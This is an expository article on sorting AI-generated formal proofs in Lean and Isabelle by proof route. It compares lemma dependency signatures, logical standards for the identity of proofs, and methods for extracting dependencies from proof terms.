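# Classifying proof routes in AI-generated formal proofs by lemmas, induction schemes and tactics

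## Formal proofs, proof routes and the classification problem

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. AI systems now produce such proofs in large numbers, often many for the same theorem. A program can check that each one is correct, but this doesn't show how many different arguments they contain. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) asks whether such a batch holds "k proofs or one proof written k ways". Anyone who wants to learn from the proofs, or to judge the system that produced them, first has to sort them by the arguments they use.

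The sorter looks for the proof route, which is the main idea by which a proof reaches its conclusion, as a mathematician would describe it. Many theorems can be proved by several routes. Franz Lemmermeyer's catalogue lists more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and groups them by method. Efforts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem also differ in route. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version, which took 11 days, essentially follows Andrew Wiles's original proof of 1995, while a project at Imperial College London is developing a more modern route.

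The theorem that there are infinitely many primes is a simpler case, and Nikolaou builds much of his study on it. Euclid's argument starts from a finite set S that is assumed to contain every prime. Let P be the product of the members of S, and let q be the least prime factor of P + 1. Since q is prime, it belongs to S and therefore divides P. But q also divides P + 1, which is a contradiction because no prime divides two consecutive integers.

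Christian Goldbach's 1730 proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the Fermat numbers, 2^(2^i) + 1 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor. If there were only k primes, each of the first k + 1 Fermat numbers would be divisible by at least one of them, so two of these Fermat numbers would share a prime factor.

Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology, in which one chooses which sets to call open. He called a set of integers open if it is a union of arithmetic progressions that extend forever in both directions. The multiples of a prime then form a closed set, meaning that the remaining integers form an open set. The union of finitely many such sets is also closed. If the finite set S contained every prime, the multiples of the primes in S would make up every integer except 1 and −1, so {1, −1} would be open. This is impossible because every nonempty open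 set contains a whole progression and is therefore infinite.

Nikolaou classes Goldbach's proof as similar to Euclid's and Furstenberg's as very dissimilar. These labels are his own judgement, and he proposes a survey of mathematicians to test them.

### Proof assistants and their libraries

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs in which a user states a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof that the program checks. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Almost every Lean project in mathematics uses Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, reports that it has 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors.

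Isabelle has its own curated library and a separate refereed collection, the Archive of Formal Proofs, which is organised like a scientific journal. Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein created the Archive in 2004, according to slides from EuroProofNet, a European research network on formal proof. Its *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries and about 325,400 lemmas. A lemma is a theorem whose main purpose is to help prove other theorems. Lean does not distinguish between the two words; as Tan notes, writers choose between them only to show human readers which results matter more.

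Lean certifies a proof with its kernel, a small program that, according to the Lean reference manual, only checks proof terms. A proof term is the complete formal object, with every inference spelled out. Few people write one by hand, because even modest theorems have very long terms. Most people instead write a tactic script, a sequence of commands called tactics that each build part of the proof. Lean then expands the script into a proof term, a process that members of the Lean community (2025) call elaboration, and the command `#print` displays the term.

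Because of this division of labour, nobody has to trust a tactic. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out, a tactic may be an arbitrarily complicated program, but it can only produce a term for the kernel to check. The same is true of an AI system that writes the script. The kernel's check requires no information about where a proof came from or the idea behind it, so it doesn't help classify proofs by route.

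Induction schemes, the principles that justify inductive arguments, also matter for proof routes. Ordinary induction proves a statement for 0 and then shows that if it holds for a number n, it holds for n + 1. Strong induction lets us assume the statement for every smaller number when proving it for n, and well-founded induction extends that idea to any ordering with no infinite descending chain.

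### What a short Lean proof invokes

The following Lean proof, which uses Mathlib, establishes that twice the sum of the numbers from 0 to n equals n(n + 1).

```
theorem sum_to_n (n : ℕ) :
    2 * (∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i) = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem, and everything after `by` is the tactic script. The tactic `induction` leaves two goals, the case of 0 and the step from n to n + 1. For the second goal, it supplies the assumption `ih`, that the formula holds for n. For 0, the tactic `simp` simplifies both sides with a large default set of library lemmas until they agree. Tan translates this tactic into English as saying that simplifying gives the result and the reader may fill in the details.

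In the induction step, `rw` rewrites the goal with three equations in turn. `Finset.sum_range_succ` splits the last term off the sum, `mul_add` multiplies out the bracket, and `ih` replaces twice the shorter sum by n(n + 1). This leaves n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), which `ring` proves by rearranging the algebra.

This proof uses ordinary induction, two library lemmas by name, and the tactics `induction`, `simp`, `rw` and `ring`. It also uses some lemmas that the script never mentions, because `simp` and `ring` use library lemmas in their own steps. Those names mostly appear only in the proof term. The full record of lemmas, induction schemes and tactics is the proof's dependency signature.

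A different route to the same formula would show up in the lemmas and inductions the proof uses. In the pairing argument traditionally credited to the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, one writes the sum forwards and backwards and adds the two lines, so that every column comes to n. A Lean version would use a lemma about reversing the order of a sum, and it could do without an induction of its own.

### The hypothesis and its two errors

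Such a record is harder to compile from ordinary mathematical prose, because authors skip steps they expect readers to supply, appeal to "a standard argument" without saying which, and refer to one theorem by several names. In a formal proof, the author or a tactic must supply every step. Each theorem in the library also has a unique full name, so two scripts that both cite `Finset.sum_range_succ` use the same fact.

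Nikolaou ran a small test of the difference. He wrote Euclid's proof in prose twice, once directly and once as a lemma followed by a corollary, and measured the texts' similarity by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses them together. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two versions scored 0.306. Euclid's proof and Goldbach's scored almost the same, 0.304, so the measure mostly reflected wording. When he formalised the two versions of Euclid's proof in Lean, they used exactly the same library facts. This is encouraging, but his Lean study covers only nineteen proofs of three theorems, and he prepared the proofs for the study with help from an AI assistant rather than sampling them from a prover.

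The hypothesis to test is that a proof's dependencies reveal its route. If it is true, proofs by the same route should have similar signatures, and proofs by different routes should have dissimilar ones. If the first prediction fails, the sorter makes a false split, putting two versions of one route into different groups. If the second fails, it makes a false merge, putting two different routes into one group.

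Euclid's proof gives an example of a false split. It uses the fact that any member q of S divides the product of S. An author may cite a lemma for this, or derive it by writing the product as q times the product of the remaining members, which is a multiple of q. Nikolaou formalised both versions, using three small lemmas in the second in place of the single one. Mathematicians would call them the same proof at two levels of detail, but a sorter who requires identical lists of lemmas will count them as two proofs.

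In the small proof checker that Nikolaou built for the first half of his study, his versions of Euclid's, Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs all cite the same two lemmas: that the least factor above 1 of any number from 2 upwards is prime, and that this factor divides the number. A sorter who gives heavy weight to shared lemmas may well make a false merge, grouping Furstenberg's proof with Euclid's even though Furstenberg's argues about open and closed sets.

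A stricter standard of similarity produces more false splits and fewer false merges. False splits inflate the count of distinct routes, so a prover that rephrases a single argument appears to have found several. A false merge can hide the only unusual proof in a batch, which may well be the one a mathematician would most want to read.

### From Hilbert's notebook to AI provers

The question is older than any proof assistant. In 1900 David Hilbert drew up a list of twenty-three open problems for a congress in Paris. In *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2003), the historian Rüdiger Thiele published a notebook entry describing another problem that Hilbert had meant to include. Hilbert never published it, and did not mention it even to Adolf Hurwitz and Hermann Minkowski, the friends who read the printer's proofs of his paper. The entry is undated, but Thiele places it in 1901 based on datable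 notes a few pages later.

Most of Hilbert's entry concerns criteria for deciding which proof of a theorem is the simplest, and Thiele summarizes the problem in those terms. But Hilbert also wrote that, given two proofs of one theorem, one should continue until one can derive each from the other, or until it is clear which different conditions and aids the two proofs use. Given two routes, he wrote, "it is necessary to investigate the area lying between the two routes". *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) treats this passage as a second, separate problem, that of telling whether two proofs are essentially the same. Hilbert's notion of "aids" is close to the idea of a dependency signature, since the lemmas that a formal proof cites are literally aids.

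Logicians have since worked on the question under the name of the identity of proofs. *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) describes the notion as somewhat slippery even in a formal setting. Lutz Straßburger observed in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* that two answers are trivial: proofs are the same if they prove the same formula, or if they agree symbol for symbol. Among proofs of one theorem, the first answer puts them all in one class and the second puts nearly every proof in its own class, so any useful standard has to lie somewhere between them.

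The way AI provers work and the way researchers score them have revived the question. Nikolaou finds that evaluation in this field relies almost entirely on pass rate and rarely examines whether two generated proofs differ. The usual figure is pass@k, which counts a theorem as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds. Such a figure provides little information about variety. In Burton (2026), *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, for example, the search on each theorem stops at the first proof that Lean accepts, so there is no second proof to compare.

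Burton looked for signs of sameness in another way. He tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an older and fairly small prover, on 244 competition problems, and it solved 42 with 32 attempts at each problem and still 42 with 64. He concludes that the model has settled into a narrow set of strategies. That may be right, but he infers it from the number of problems solved, not from the proofs. A prover could fail on the hard problems and still write varied proofs of the ones it can solve.

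The pressure is similar outside the benchmarks. Tan complains that projects which formalise mathematics with language models "only care that their target theorems are true". In October 2026 OpenAI released 721 machine-generated mathematical manuscripts, with Lean formalisations for about 42% of the main results. The collection came grouped into 373 families, so a person or program had judged which manuscripts were similar. Nikolaou suggests that measures of distance between proofs could be used to audit that judgement.

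The ideas in real AI-generated proofs can be harder to identify than those in the tidy example above. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) prints two models' Lean proofs of a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad. The hardest part is showing that x is less than 45/8 whenever 4x²/(1 − √(1 + 2x))² is less than 2x + 9. A textbook solution first simplifies the fraction to (1 + √(1 + 2x))², and the bound then follows in a few lines.

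The model that the researchers trained with rewards for individual tactics assumes the opposite, that x is at least 45/8, in order to contradict the given inequality. It clears the denominator and then calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for a proof of an inequality by multiplying and adding inequalities already available. The script does not include the main simplification from the textbook solution, and only the proof term could show whether the search found an equivalent step.

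## Deciding when two proofs count as the same

Sorting proofs into routes requires a rule for deciding which proofs belong together. Logicians have proposed several, which differ in what they ignore. Nikolaou orders such rules from strict to lax and looks for the first one under which two proofs count as the same. In that order, the rules require two proofs to share a term, a normal form, a pattern of links between formulas, a set of premises, computational content, or only the theorem they prove.

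### Terms and normal forms

By the strictest standard, two proofs are the same if their proof terms match symbol for symbol, ignoring variable names. Few pairs of proofs meet this standard. In Nikolaou's small proof checker, the term for Euclid's direct proof has 74 nodes and the term for the version with a lemma and a corollary has 94, so the two count as different proofs.

In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a looser standard, under which two proofs are the same if they have the same normal form. We reach the normal form by removing detours. If a proof establishes a lemma about every finite set and then applies it to one set, S, we can delete the lemma and write out its argument for S directly. We can also replace a local abbreviation with whatever it stands for. The term is in normal form when no such step remains. Nikolaou's two versions of Euclid's proof meet this standard in his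 checker, where each reduces in seven steps to the same term of 78 nodes.

In *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, Došen calls this the Normalization Conjecture and compares it to Church's thesis, the claim that the formal definition of a computable function captures the informal idea. Neither claim can be formally proved, because each equates a precise notion with an intuitive one. We can only check whether the precise notion agrees with our judgement in particular cases.

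Solomon Feferman thought that some reductions do not preserve the identity of a proof, because a proof that establishes a general statement and then specialises it contains more information than the reduced proof, which covers only the special case. Prawitz replied that he thinks of a proof as the result of applying operations to reach a conclusion, not as a collection of sentences. Feferman's point also applies to Euclid's proof, since the longer version includes a lemma that every finite set misses some prime, which a mathematician could reuse elsewhere. For sorting routes, though, Prawitz's answer seems better, because both versions rest on the same idea.

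Normal forms work less well in Lean. Nikolaou wrote two Lean proofs for each of three theorems, the second only a rearrangement of the first, and no pair had the same normal form. Different tactics produce terms with different structures even when they carry out the same proof step. For instance, the tactic `induction` produces a different term from a direct call to `Nat.rec`, the induction principle for natural numbers.

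The terms also become very large. One of his proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational has 164 tokens (roughly, words or symbols) of source text, and its normal form has 12,836 nodes. Even this is only a partial reduction. Nikolaou removes the detours within each proof but does not expand the library's lemmas, because he considers doing so throughout Mathlib infeasible.

### Links between formulas

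At about the same time as Prawitz, Joachim Lambek suggested comparing proofs by how far they generalise. We can derive p from "p and p" in two ways, by taking either the left copy or the right one. If we replace the right copy with another statement, q, the first derivation still gives p but the second gives q, so Lambek counts them as different proofs. We can record the difference by drawing a line from the p in the conclusion to the copy it came from. By this standard, which Došen calls the Generality Conjecture, two proofs are the same if they have the same pattern of lines.

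The two conjectures sometimes disagree. Take the statement "p implies p, and p implies p". One proof establishes "p implies p" once and uses it for both halves, while another establishes it separately for each half. Removing the detour from the first proof gives the second, so they have the same normal form. But the second proof would also work for "p implies p, and q implies q", and the first would not, so they differ in generality. This is awkward for a sorter, because proving a lemma once and using it twice is an ordinary way to tidy a proof. *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs* (Pistone, 2021) also notes that the two conjectures can conflict, and adds that in some systems no algorithm can decide whether two derivations represent the same proof.

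Došen reported in a 2003 survey that nobody had yet investigated generality outside propositional logic. Nikolaou adapts the idea for his checker by recording which parts of the theorem link to which places in which lemmas. The direct and lemma-based versions of Euclid's proof have identical links, but the finer version, which replaces one lemma with three, has a similarity of only 0.429 to the direct version. He doesn't use links in his Lean study.

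### Premises and computational content

Under the next standard, two proofs are the same if they have the same direct premises, meaning the library theorems that each proof itself uses. The order of the steps and the wording of the script don't matter. This standard is the closest of these to comparing dependency signatures.

In Lean, the direct and lemma-based versions of Euclid's proof use the same 33 library theorems, and the two corresponding proofs about the square root of 2 use the same 114. But the two inductive proofs of Gauss's sum, which Nikolaou regards as the same, use 37 and 35, and the finer version of Euclid's proof uses 38. Requiring identical library theorems would separate the two Gauss proofs, and would separate the finer Euclid proof from the other two versions, so exact equality is too strict here as well.

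A different standard compares what proofs compute. A proof that something exists often contains a method for finding it. For example, Euclid's proof shows how to find a prime missing from any given finite set of primes. Two proofs have the same computational content if their methods always find the same object. On his ladder, Nikolaou places this standard above the pattern of links, but he points out that neither is stricter in general, so their order is a choice.

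### Proof irrelevance in Lean

The laxest standard counts two proofs as the same whenever they prove the same theorem, and it is the one built into Lean. Under a rule called proof irrelevance, Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of a statement as equal by definition. One line of Lean is enough to show this:

```
example (p : Prop) (a b : p) : a = b := rfl
```

Here `p` is any statement, and `a` and `b` are any two proofs of it. The term `rfl` proves that something equals itself, and the kernel accepts it here because it treats `a` and `b` as the same object.

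The rule is convenient in mathematics. Lean can represent a prime as a number packaged with a proof that it is prime. Without proof irrelevance, the number 7 with one such proof might count as a different object from the number 7 with another. But the rule also makes the kernel's notion of equality useless for sorting proofs. Nikolaou used the kernel to compare nineteen of his Lean proofs and three copies with renamed variables, testing all 70 pairs that prove the same theorem. Every pair came out equal, including Euclid's proof and Furstenberg's.

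Došen considers the part of intuitionistic logic (logic that doesn't assume every statement is either true or false) that uses only "and" and "implies". Došen reports that adding any further general equation between derivations to Prawitz's normal-form standard makes all derivations with the same assumptions and conclusion equal. A standard looser than Prawitz's that still separates some of these derivations has to draw on something other than such equations, for example the lemmas that a proof cites.

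### Counting proofs with an automated prover

Jesse Alama tried a more practical approach in *Proof identity for mere mortals*. He begins with what he calls the Infinitude of Proof problem, which is that a theorem with one formal proof has infinitely many, because we can always add unused premises or reorder some of the steps. We can exclude the simplest variations by requiring a proof to use all its premises and never derive the same formula twice, and by counting proofs that differ only in the order of their steps as one. Many trivial variants remain.

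He worries that normalisation errs in the opposite direction. He associates it with a Canonicity Principle, which says that every theorem has a canonical proof, and asks whether this is compatible with the fact that some theorems have several proofs. The worry seems overstated. Normalisation gives each derivation a normal form, but derivations of the same theorem can have different normal forms. Lambek's two derivations of p from "p and p" are an example.

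Alama's own proposal uses Prover9, an automated prover that assumes a theorem is false and draws consequences, called clauses, until it reaches a contradiction. It normally stops there, but it can continue and report each new way of reaching a contradiction as another proof. Because Prover9 discards many redundant clauses, the search sometimes runs out of new inferences, which leaves a finite list of proofs. Alama wrote a tool, Hilbert9, to run these searches and tried it on problems from TPTP, a standard test library for automated provers.

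The first problem, ALG011-1, concerns a monoid (a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element) divided into two nonempty parts, C and D. The task is to show that two conditions cannot both hold: every product of two elements of C lies in D, and every product of two elements of D lies in C. Prover9 found 374 proofs, with lengths from 20 to 44.

Two of these proofs had the minimum length, and each contained two clauses that the other lacked. One of these clauses ended with "or A is in C", and its counterpart in the other proof ended with "or A is not in D". These endings mean the same thing because every element is in exactly one of C and D, so Alama concluded that the two proofs are probably the same. But the equivalence covers only one of the two differing clauses in each proof, and he admits that the argument is not conclusive.

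The second problem, LAT381+1, is to prove that least upper bounds are unique. Prover9 found eight proofs before the search became too slow to continue. The problem has sixteen premises, but six are enough to prove the result. When Alama kept only those six, the search finished with exactly five proofs. Each was 28 or 29 clauses long, and all five had 27 clauses in common.

For RNG126+1, a version of the Chinese remainder theorem for rings, Alama reduced the premises from 47 to nine. Prover9 had found one proof of the original problem within the search limits he set, and it found exactly two proofs of the reduced problem. The longer proof has 51 clauses, including 37 of the shorter proof's 38, but Alama still describes it as following a different line of reasoning.

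These results show that counts of formal proofs can mislead. The number of proofs the prover finds depends on which premises are available, even when the theorem stays the same. A set of 374 proofs may contain very few ideas, and two proofs may share most of their steps and still seem different to a reader. The method also has a narrow range, since Alama chose problems that Prover9 could solve in under a minute, and an exhaustive search is impossible in general. He ultimately judges each pair by eye, and suspects that there may be no universal method for deciding whether two proofs are the same.

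### Nikolaou's two test sets

Nikolaou instead chose proofs whose relationships he considered uncontroversial, then tested which formal measures match his judgments. His first test set contains five proofs that no finite set contains exactly the primes: Goldbach's, Furstenberg's, and three versions of Euclid's (direct, lemma-based and finer). He regards the three versions of Euclid's proof as the same.

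Nikolaou wrote all five proofs for his own checker and gave them a shared library of twenty lemmas. The checker verifies that each proof uses the lemmas correctly, but it does not verify the lemmas themselves. Each lemma comes with a list of the facts it depends on, a set of subject codes that he assigned by hand, and a realizer, which is a small program that carries out the lemma's computation.

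He acknowledges two weaknesses in this arrangement: it covers only one theorem, and he built the library himself. He therefore repeated the study in Lean with Mathlib, using nineteen proofs of three theorems. For each theorem, he chose a base proof and labelled the others by comparing them with it. A "same" proof presents the base argument differently, a "finer" one spells it out in smaller steps, and the remaining proofs are "similar" or "dissimilar".

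| Label | Infinitely many primes | Square root of 2 | Gauss's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Euclid's proof, by contradiction | Parity and strong induction | Ordinary induction, finished by `ring` |
| Same | Euclid's proof as a lemma and corollary | The base proof as two lemmas | `Nat.rec`, with the induction step as a lemma |
| Finer | Euclid's proof with some steps expanded | The base proof with an even/odd case split and explicit cancellations | Induction with every rewrite justified separately |
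| Similar | Mathlib's theorem based on n! + 1; Goldbach's proof | Tennenbaum's descent; counting factors of 2 | Pairing the sum with its reverse |
| Dissimilar | Furstenberg's proof; divergence of the sum of 1/p over the primes | Mathlib's theorem that √2 is irrational | The hockey-stick identity for binomial coefficients; Faulhaber's formula with Bernoulli numbers |

The second theorem is that if a² = 2b² for natural numbers a and b, then b = 0. In the base proof, a² is even, so a is even and we can write it as 2c. Substituting 2c for a gives b² = 2c², so b and c form a smaller solution. Strong induction then rules out every solution with b above 0.

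Stanley Tennenbaum's proof also produces a smaller solution, but it replaces a and b with 2b − a and a − b. The other "similar" proof counts how often 2 occurs as a factor. The factor 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b², so the two cannot be equal unless both are 0.

"Same" and "finer" clearly mean one route, and "dissimilar" clearly means another, but "similar" could mean either, so the labels don't divide the proofs into routes. Tennenbaum's proof follows the same plan as the base proof but shrinks the solution differently. Counting factors of 2 gives a contradiction without any smaller solution, and many mathematicians would call that a separate route.

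Another "similar" proof cites Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Mathlib proves that theorem by taking the least prime factor of n! + 1, and Nikolaou, who labelled the proofs, later writes that this proof and Euclid's "make the same argument". A sorter who treats every "similar" proof as a different route would therefore record a false merge for grouping the two.

The labels also compare each proof only with its base. They don't tell us, for example, how close Goldbach's proof is to Furstenberg's.

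### When the standards conflict

The standards also give sharply different results on Nikolaou's first test set. Each of its proofs refutes the assumption that a finite set S contains every prime, so he ran the proofs as programs on particular choices of S. Whenever a proof uses the assumption that some prime belongs to S, the program checks whether it does. The run continues if the prime is in S, and otherwise the program returns the missing prime.

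Take S = {2, 3, 5, 7}. Euclid's proof multiplies the members and adds 1, which gives 211. The program returns the least prime factor of this number, which is 211 itself because 211 is prime. Goldbach's proof goes through the Fermat numbers in order. The first two, 3 and 5, are in S, but the third, 17, is not, so the program returns 17.

Furstenberg's proof uses the set of integers that are not multiples of any member of S. This set is open and contains 1, so it contains a whole arithmetic progression through 1. The program constructs this progression with step 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, which gives 1, 211, 421 and so on. The next step requires a member greater than 1, and the program takes the first, 211. Its least prime factor is again 211, so the program returns the same prime as Euclid's.

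Nikolaou repeated the comparison on all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs returned the same prime every time, the least prime factor of the product plus 1. For {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13}, the product plus 1 is 30,031, or 59 × 509, so both return 59. Goldbach's proof agreed with Euclid's on 16% of the sets. Furstenberg's proof is therefore the same as Euclid's in computational content, while Goldbach's is different, which reverses the order in Nikolaou's labels.

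This agreement depends on how Nikolaou programmed the lemma that a nonempty open set contains arbitrarily large numbers. The lemma doesn't specify which large number to pick. When he changed the realizer to return the second number above 1 in the progression instead of the first, the two proofs went from agreeing on all 1,024 sets to agreeing on none. For {2, 3}, Furstenberg's proof gave 13 and Euclid's gave 7.

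After the change, the two proofs never give the same prime. If P is the product of the members of S, Euclid's prime divides P + 1 and Furstenberg's now divides 2P + 1. A prime that divided both would also divide 2(P + 1) − (2P + 1) = 1, and no prime does. Nikolaou defends P + 1 as the natural choice, and it probably is, but Furstenberg's original proof doesn't require it.

Logicians had already found a similar connection by another method. Baaz, Hetzl and colleagues (2008), in *CERES*, formalised a version of Furstenberg's proof and used a computer to remove its lemmas about open and closed sets, leaving only arguments about numbers. Their method can extract several such arguments from one proof, and they showed that Euclid's is among them. So Furstenberg's proof contains Euclid's, but extracting it requires some choices, which fits well with the realizer test.

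Nikolaou credits the observation to Idris Mercer's *On Furstenberg's proof of the infinitude of primes* (2009), which showed that the proof works without any topology. In Cut the Knot's *Infinitude of Primes*, the argument starts from the integers that are not multiples of a given prime, which form a finite union of arithmetic progressions. If there were only finitely many primes, the integers that are not multiples of any of them would be 1 and −1. But this set is also a finite union of intersections of progressions. Each intersection is either empty or infinite, so the union cannot have exactly two members.

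Removing the topology from Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't by itself turn it into Euclid's proof. An informal research note, *Updates on Euclid's theorem*, makes this distinction and attributes the stronger claim, that both proofs rest on the same idea, to another author. Its sequel, *Equivalence and reduction between naturally formalized proofs*, argues that implications between the proofs' lemmas connect Furstenberg's proof to Mercer's and Mercer's to Euclid's, but don't connect Euler's proof to any of them. The sequel acknowledges that its formal versions of the proofs are still quite informal.

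The table below gives each standard's verdict on the proofs in Nikolaou's checker, compared with the direct version of Euclid's proof.

| Standard | Lemma-based Euclid | Finer Euclid | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same term | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Same normal form | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Same links | Same | Different | Different | Different |
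| Same premises | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Same computational content | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Same theorem | Same | Same | Same | Same |

No standard in the table counts the three versions of Euclid's proof as the same and Furstenberg's as different. The first four count the finer version as a different proof, and the last two count Euclid's proof and Furstenberg's as the same. This is a good reason to replace a yes-or-no standard with a degree of similarity, as Nikolaou does.

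The right grouping also depends on its purpose. Euclid's proof and Furstenberg's give the same bound on the next missing prime, so someone who wants only that bound has little reason to separate them. Someone looking for different proof routes will want to separate them, because a mathematician would describe Euclid's as an argument about factors and Furstenberg's as an argument about open sets.

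### Where reference labels come from

Testing a measure of similarity requires labels that don't depend on the measure. Nikolaou acknowledges that all his results about agreement with intuition rely on his own labels. The risk that these labels aren't independent is greater than usual because he also selected the proofs and wrote them out. The dispute over Furstenberg's proof also suggests that even well-known examples are less settled than they look.

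Nikolaou proposes a survey in which mathematicians would compare all 51 pairs of Lean proofs that share a theorem, in random order. They would read a one-paragraph sketch of each proof and score the pair from 1 (the same proof) to 7 (completely different proofs). He would then measure how well the raters agree and how closely each formal measure follows their median rating. When his paper appeared in November 2026, he had prepared the survey but not run it.

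The survey extends work by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, who studied how mathematicians appraise single proofs and found that these judgements cluster along a few dimensions. Judgements of similarity may have several dimensions too. One rater might give Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs a 6 because their concepts differ, and another might give them a 2 because both proofs lead to the same number. The average of 4 would describe neither opinion, so the spread of the ratings matters as much as the median.

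Sketches help raters focus on the idea of a proof instead of Lean's syntax, which suits the classification of routes. But the ratings then depend on how the sketches describe the proofs. For example, a sketch that calls Furstenberg's proof "topological" already emphasises one side of the comparison. For proofs from an AI system, somebody would first have to write the sketches, and it may be unclear what to write when a script leaves its main step to an automatic search.

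To group proofs by their ratings, the sorter has to decide how similar two proofs must be to share a route. If r is the median rating of a pair on the seven-point scale, (7 − r)/6 converts it to a similarity between 0 and 1. It would help to also ask raters directly whether the two proofs share a route. A batch of 100 proofs has 4,950 pairs, so in practice experts could rate only a sample. The sample should include pairs that look alike but may use different ideas, as well as pairs that look different but may use the same idea.

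## Extracting lemma dependencies from Lean and Isabelle

To measure how similar two proofs are, we first need a list of what each one uses. For a Lean proof, this could be the names written in the script, the constants in the proof term, the direct premises among those constants, or the dependency closure. These lists can differ greatly in length. Nikolaou's shortest proof that there are infinitely many primes is a two-line script that cites the divergence of the sum of 1/p over the primes. It has 8 direct premises, and its closure contains 16,247 constants.

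Before making these lists, the sorter should compile every proof against the same version of Mathlib, as Nikolaou did. Mathlib's contributors rename lemmas and rewrite their proofs, so the same script can give different lists under different versions.

### From the script to the proof term

The proof script is the easiest place to look for lemma dependencies. The proof of Gauss's sum shown earlier, `sum_to_n`, names the library lemmas `Finset.sum_range_succ` and `mul_add`, and a program can find both without running Lean. But the script omits the lemmas that `simp` and `ring` apply automatically. One theorem can also appear under two names, because inside a block that begins with `namespace Nat`, for example, an author can shorten `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` to `exists_infinite_primes`.

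A script can also name a lemma that the finished proof doesn't use. *Dependencies in Formal Mathematics* (Alama, Mamane and Urban, 2011) gives an example from Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. A user defines a tactic `Foo` that tries to apply the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and then tries to finish with either a theorem of the user's choice or an automatic search. If the user calls `Foo` with the Feit–Thompson theorem, the script names only that theorem, but the finished step may use Feit–Thompson, Bolzano–Weierstrass or something else the search found.

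It is safer to let Lean build the proof term and then read the constants in it. A constant is a named item from outside the proof, such as a theorem, a definition or a type. This short program prints the constants in `sum_to_n`:

```
open Lean in
run_meta do
  let info ← getConstInfo ``sum_to_n
  let some proof := info.value? | return
  for c in proof.getUsedConstants do
    logInfo m!"{c}"
```

The second line of the program's body retrieves the proof term, and the loop prints each constant once. Local names such as `n` and the induction hypothesis `ih` are not constants, so they don't appear.

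The resulting list is complete, but much of it has little to do with the argument. For example, `Nat.lt_irrefl` is Lean's theorem that no natural number is less than itself. Its proof script cites one lemma, `Nat.not_succ_le_self` (n + 1 is never at most n). The proof term also contains `LT.lt`, which provides the symbol <, and `instLTNat`, which defines < for natural numbers.

In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted the dependencies for the whole Mathlib library as it stood on 2 February 2026. Their graph has 308,129 declarations (theorems, definitions and other named items) and 8,436,366 links, each running from a declaration to something it uses. They found that Lean had inserted 74.2% of the links itself while processing the notation, so only about a quarter correspond to something a person wrote in the source.

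### Implicit arguments

Most of these automatic links come from type classes. A type class describes a structure, such as having an addition or an order, and an instance records that a particular type has it. When an author writes a + 0 = a, Lean finds the addition and zero for a's type and passes them to the lemmas as implicit arguments, which the author doesn't write out.

Two proofs about natural numbers will share many of these constants even if they take different routes. Li and colleagues compare `Nat.add_left_comm`, which states that a + (b + c) = b + (a + c), with `Nat.add_right_comm`, which states that a + b + c = a + c + b. Both have the same eight premises: two lemmas about addition, three that handle equality, and three that supply the plus sign.

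Proofs of the same theorem also overlap because they share its statement. The constants in that statement can't help to separate the routes. According to Li and colleagues, 43.9% of Mathlib's links come only from proofs (or the bodies of definitions), 8.1% only from statements, and 48.0% from both. So a little over half of the links from proofs lead to something the statement already mentions. A sorter can subtract the statement's constants from every list.

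Nikolaou draws each proof term as a tree and erases its implicit and instance arguments, but his lists of direct premises still seem to include some theorems from the erased parts. For instance, his two-line proof about primes has 8 direct premises, even though its simplified tree has only 7 nodes. The extra theorems may be routine facts about a number system, such as that its order respects addition. Excluding them requires erasing the arguments before collecting the constants. However, this can also remove the number or set to which a proof applies a lemma, since that can be an implicit argument too.

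### Auxiliary lemmas and unused steps

Lean sometimes moves part of a proof into a separate lemma and generates the lemma's name from the theorem's name. Nikolaou discovered this when he tested `Ealpha`, a copy of Euclid's proof in which he had changed only the names of the variables. Lean generated lemmas for it with names such as `PD.Primes.Ealpha._proof_1_1`. The original proof's generated lemmas had different names, so the two proofs looked different when he compared their raw terms. He fixed this by canonicalising the names, which means replacing them with standard ones that don't depend on the theorem's name.

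Coq does something similar. Alama and colleagues write that its `intuition` tactic may create a lemma with a name such as `BolzanoWeierstrass_subproofN` and use it to finish the step. Their tracker lists the new lemma as a dependency of the main theorem, and lists the lemma's own dependencies separately.

Standard names solve only part of the problem, because the main term still omits the library lemmas used inside an auxiliary lemma. Nikolaou compares two versions of the parity proof about the square root of 2. The term for the base version has 6,385 nodes, most of them left by an automatic tactic. The term for the version split into two lemmas has only 154, because the corresponding material is in auxiliary lemmas. The two trees have a similarity of 0.04, which rises to 0.82 after he unfolds the auxiliary lemmas, replacing their names with their proofs, and simplifies the result.

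It also makes sense to unfold helper lemmas that an author or an AI prover states before the main theorem, as Nikolaou does. If the sorter treats them as library lemmas, each proof will have a set of names that no other proof shares. For AI-generated files, a sensible rule is to unfold every lemma proved in the file.
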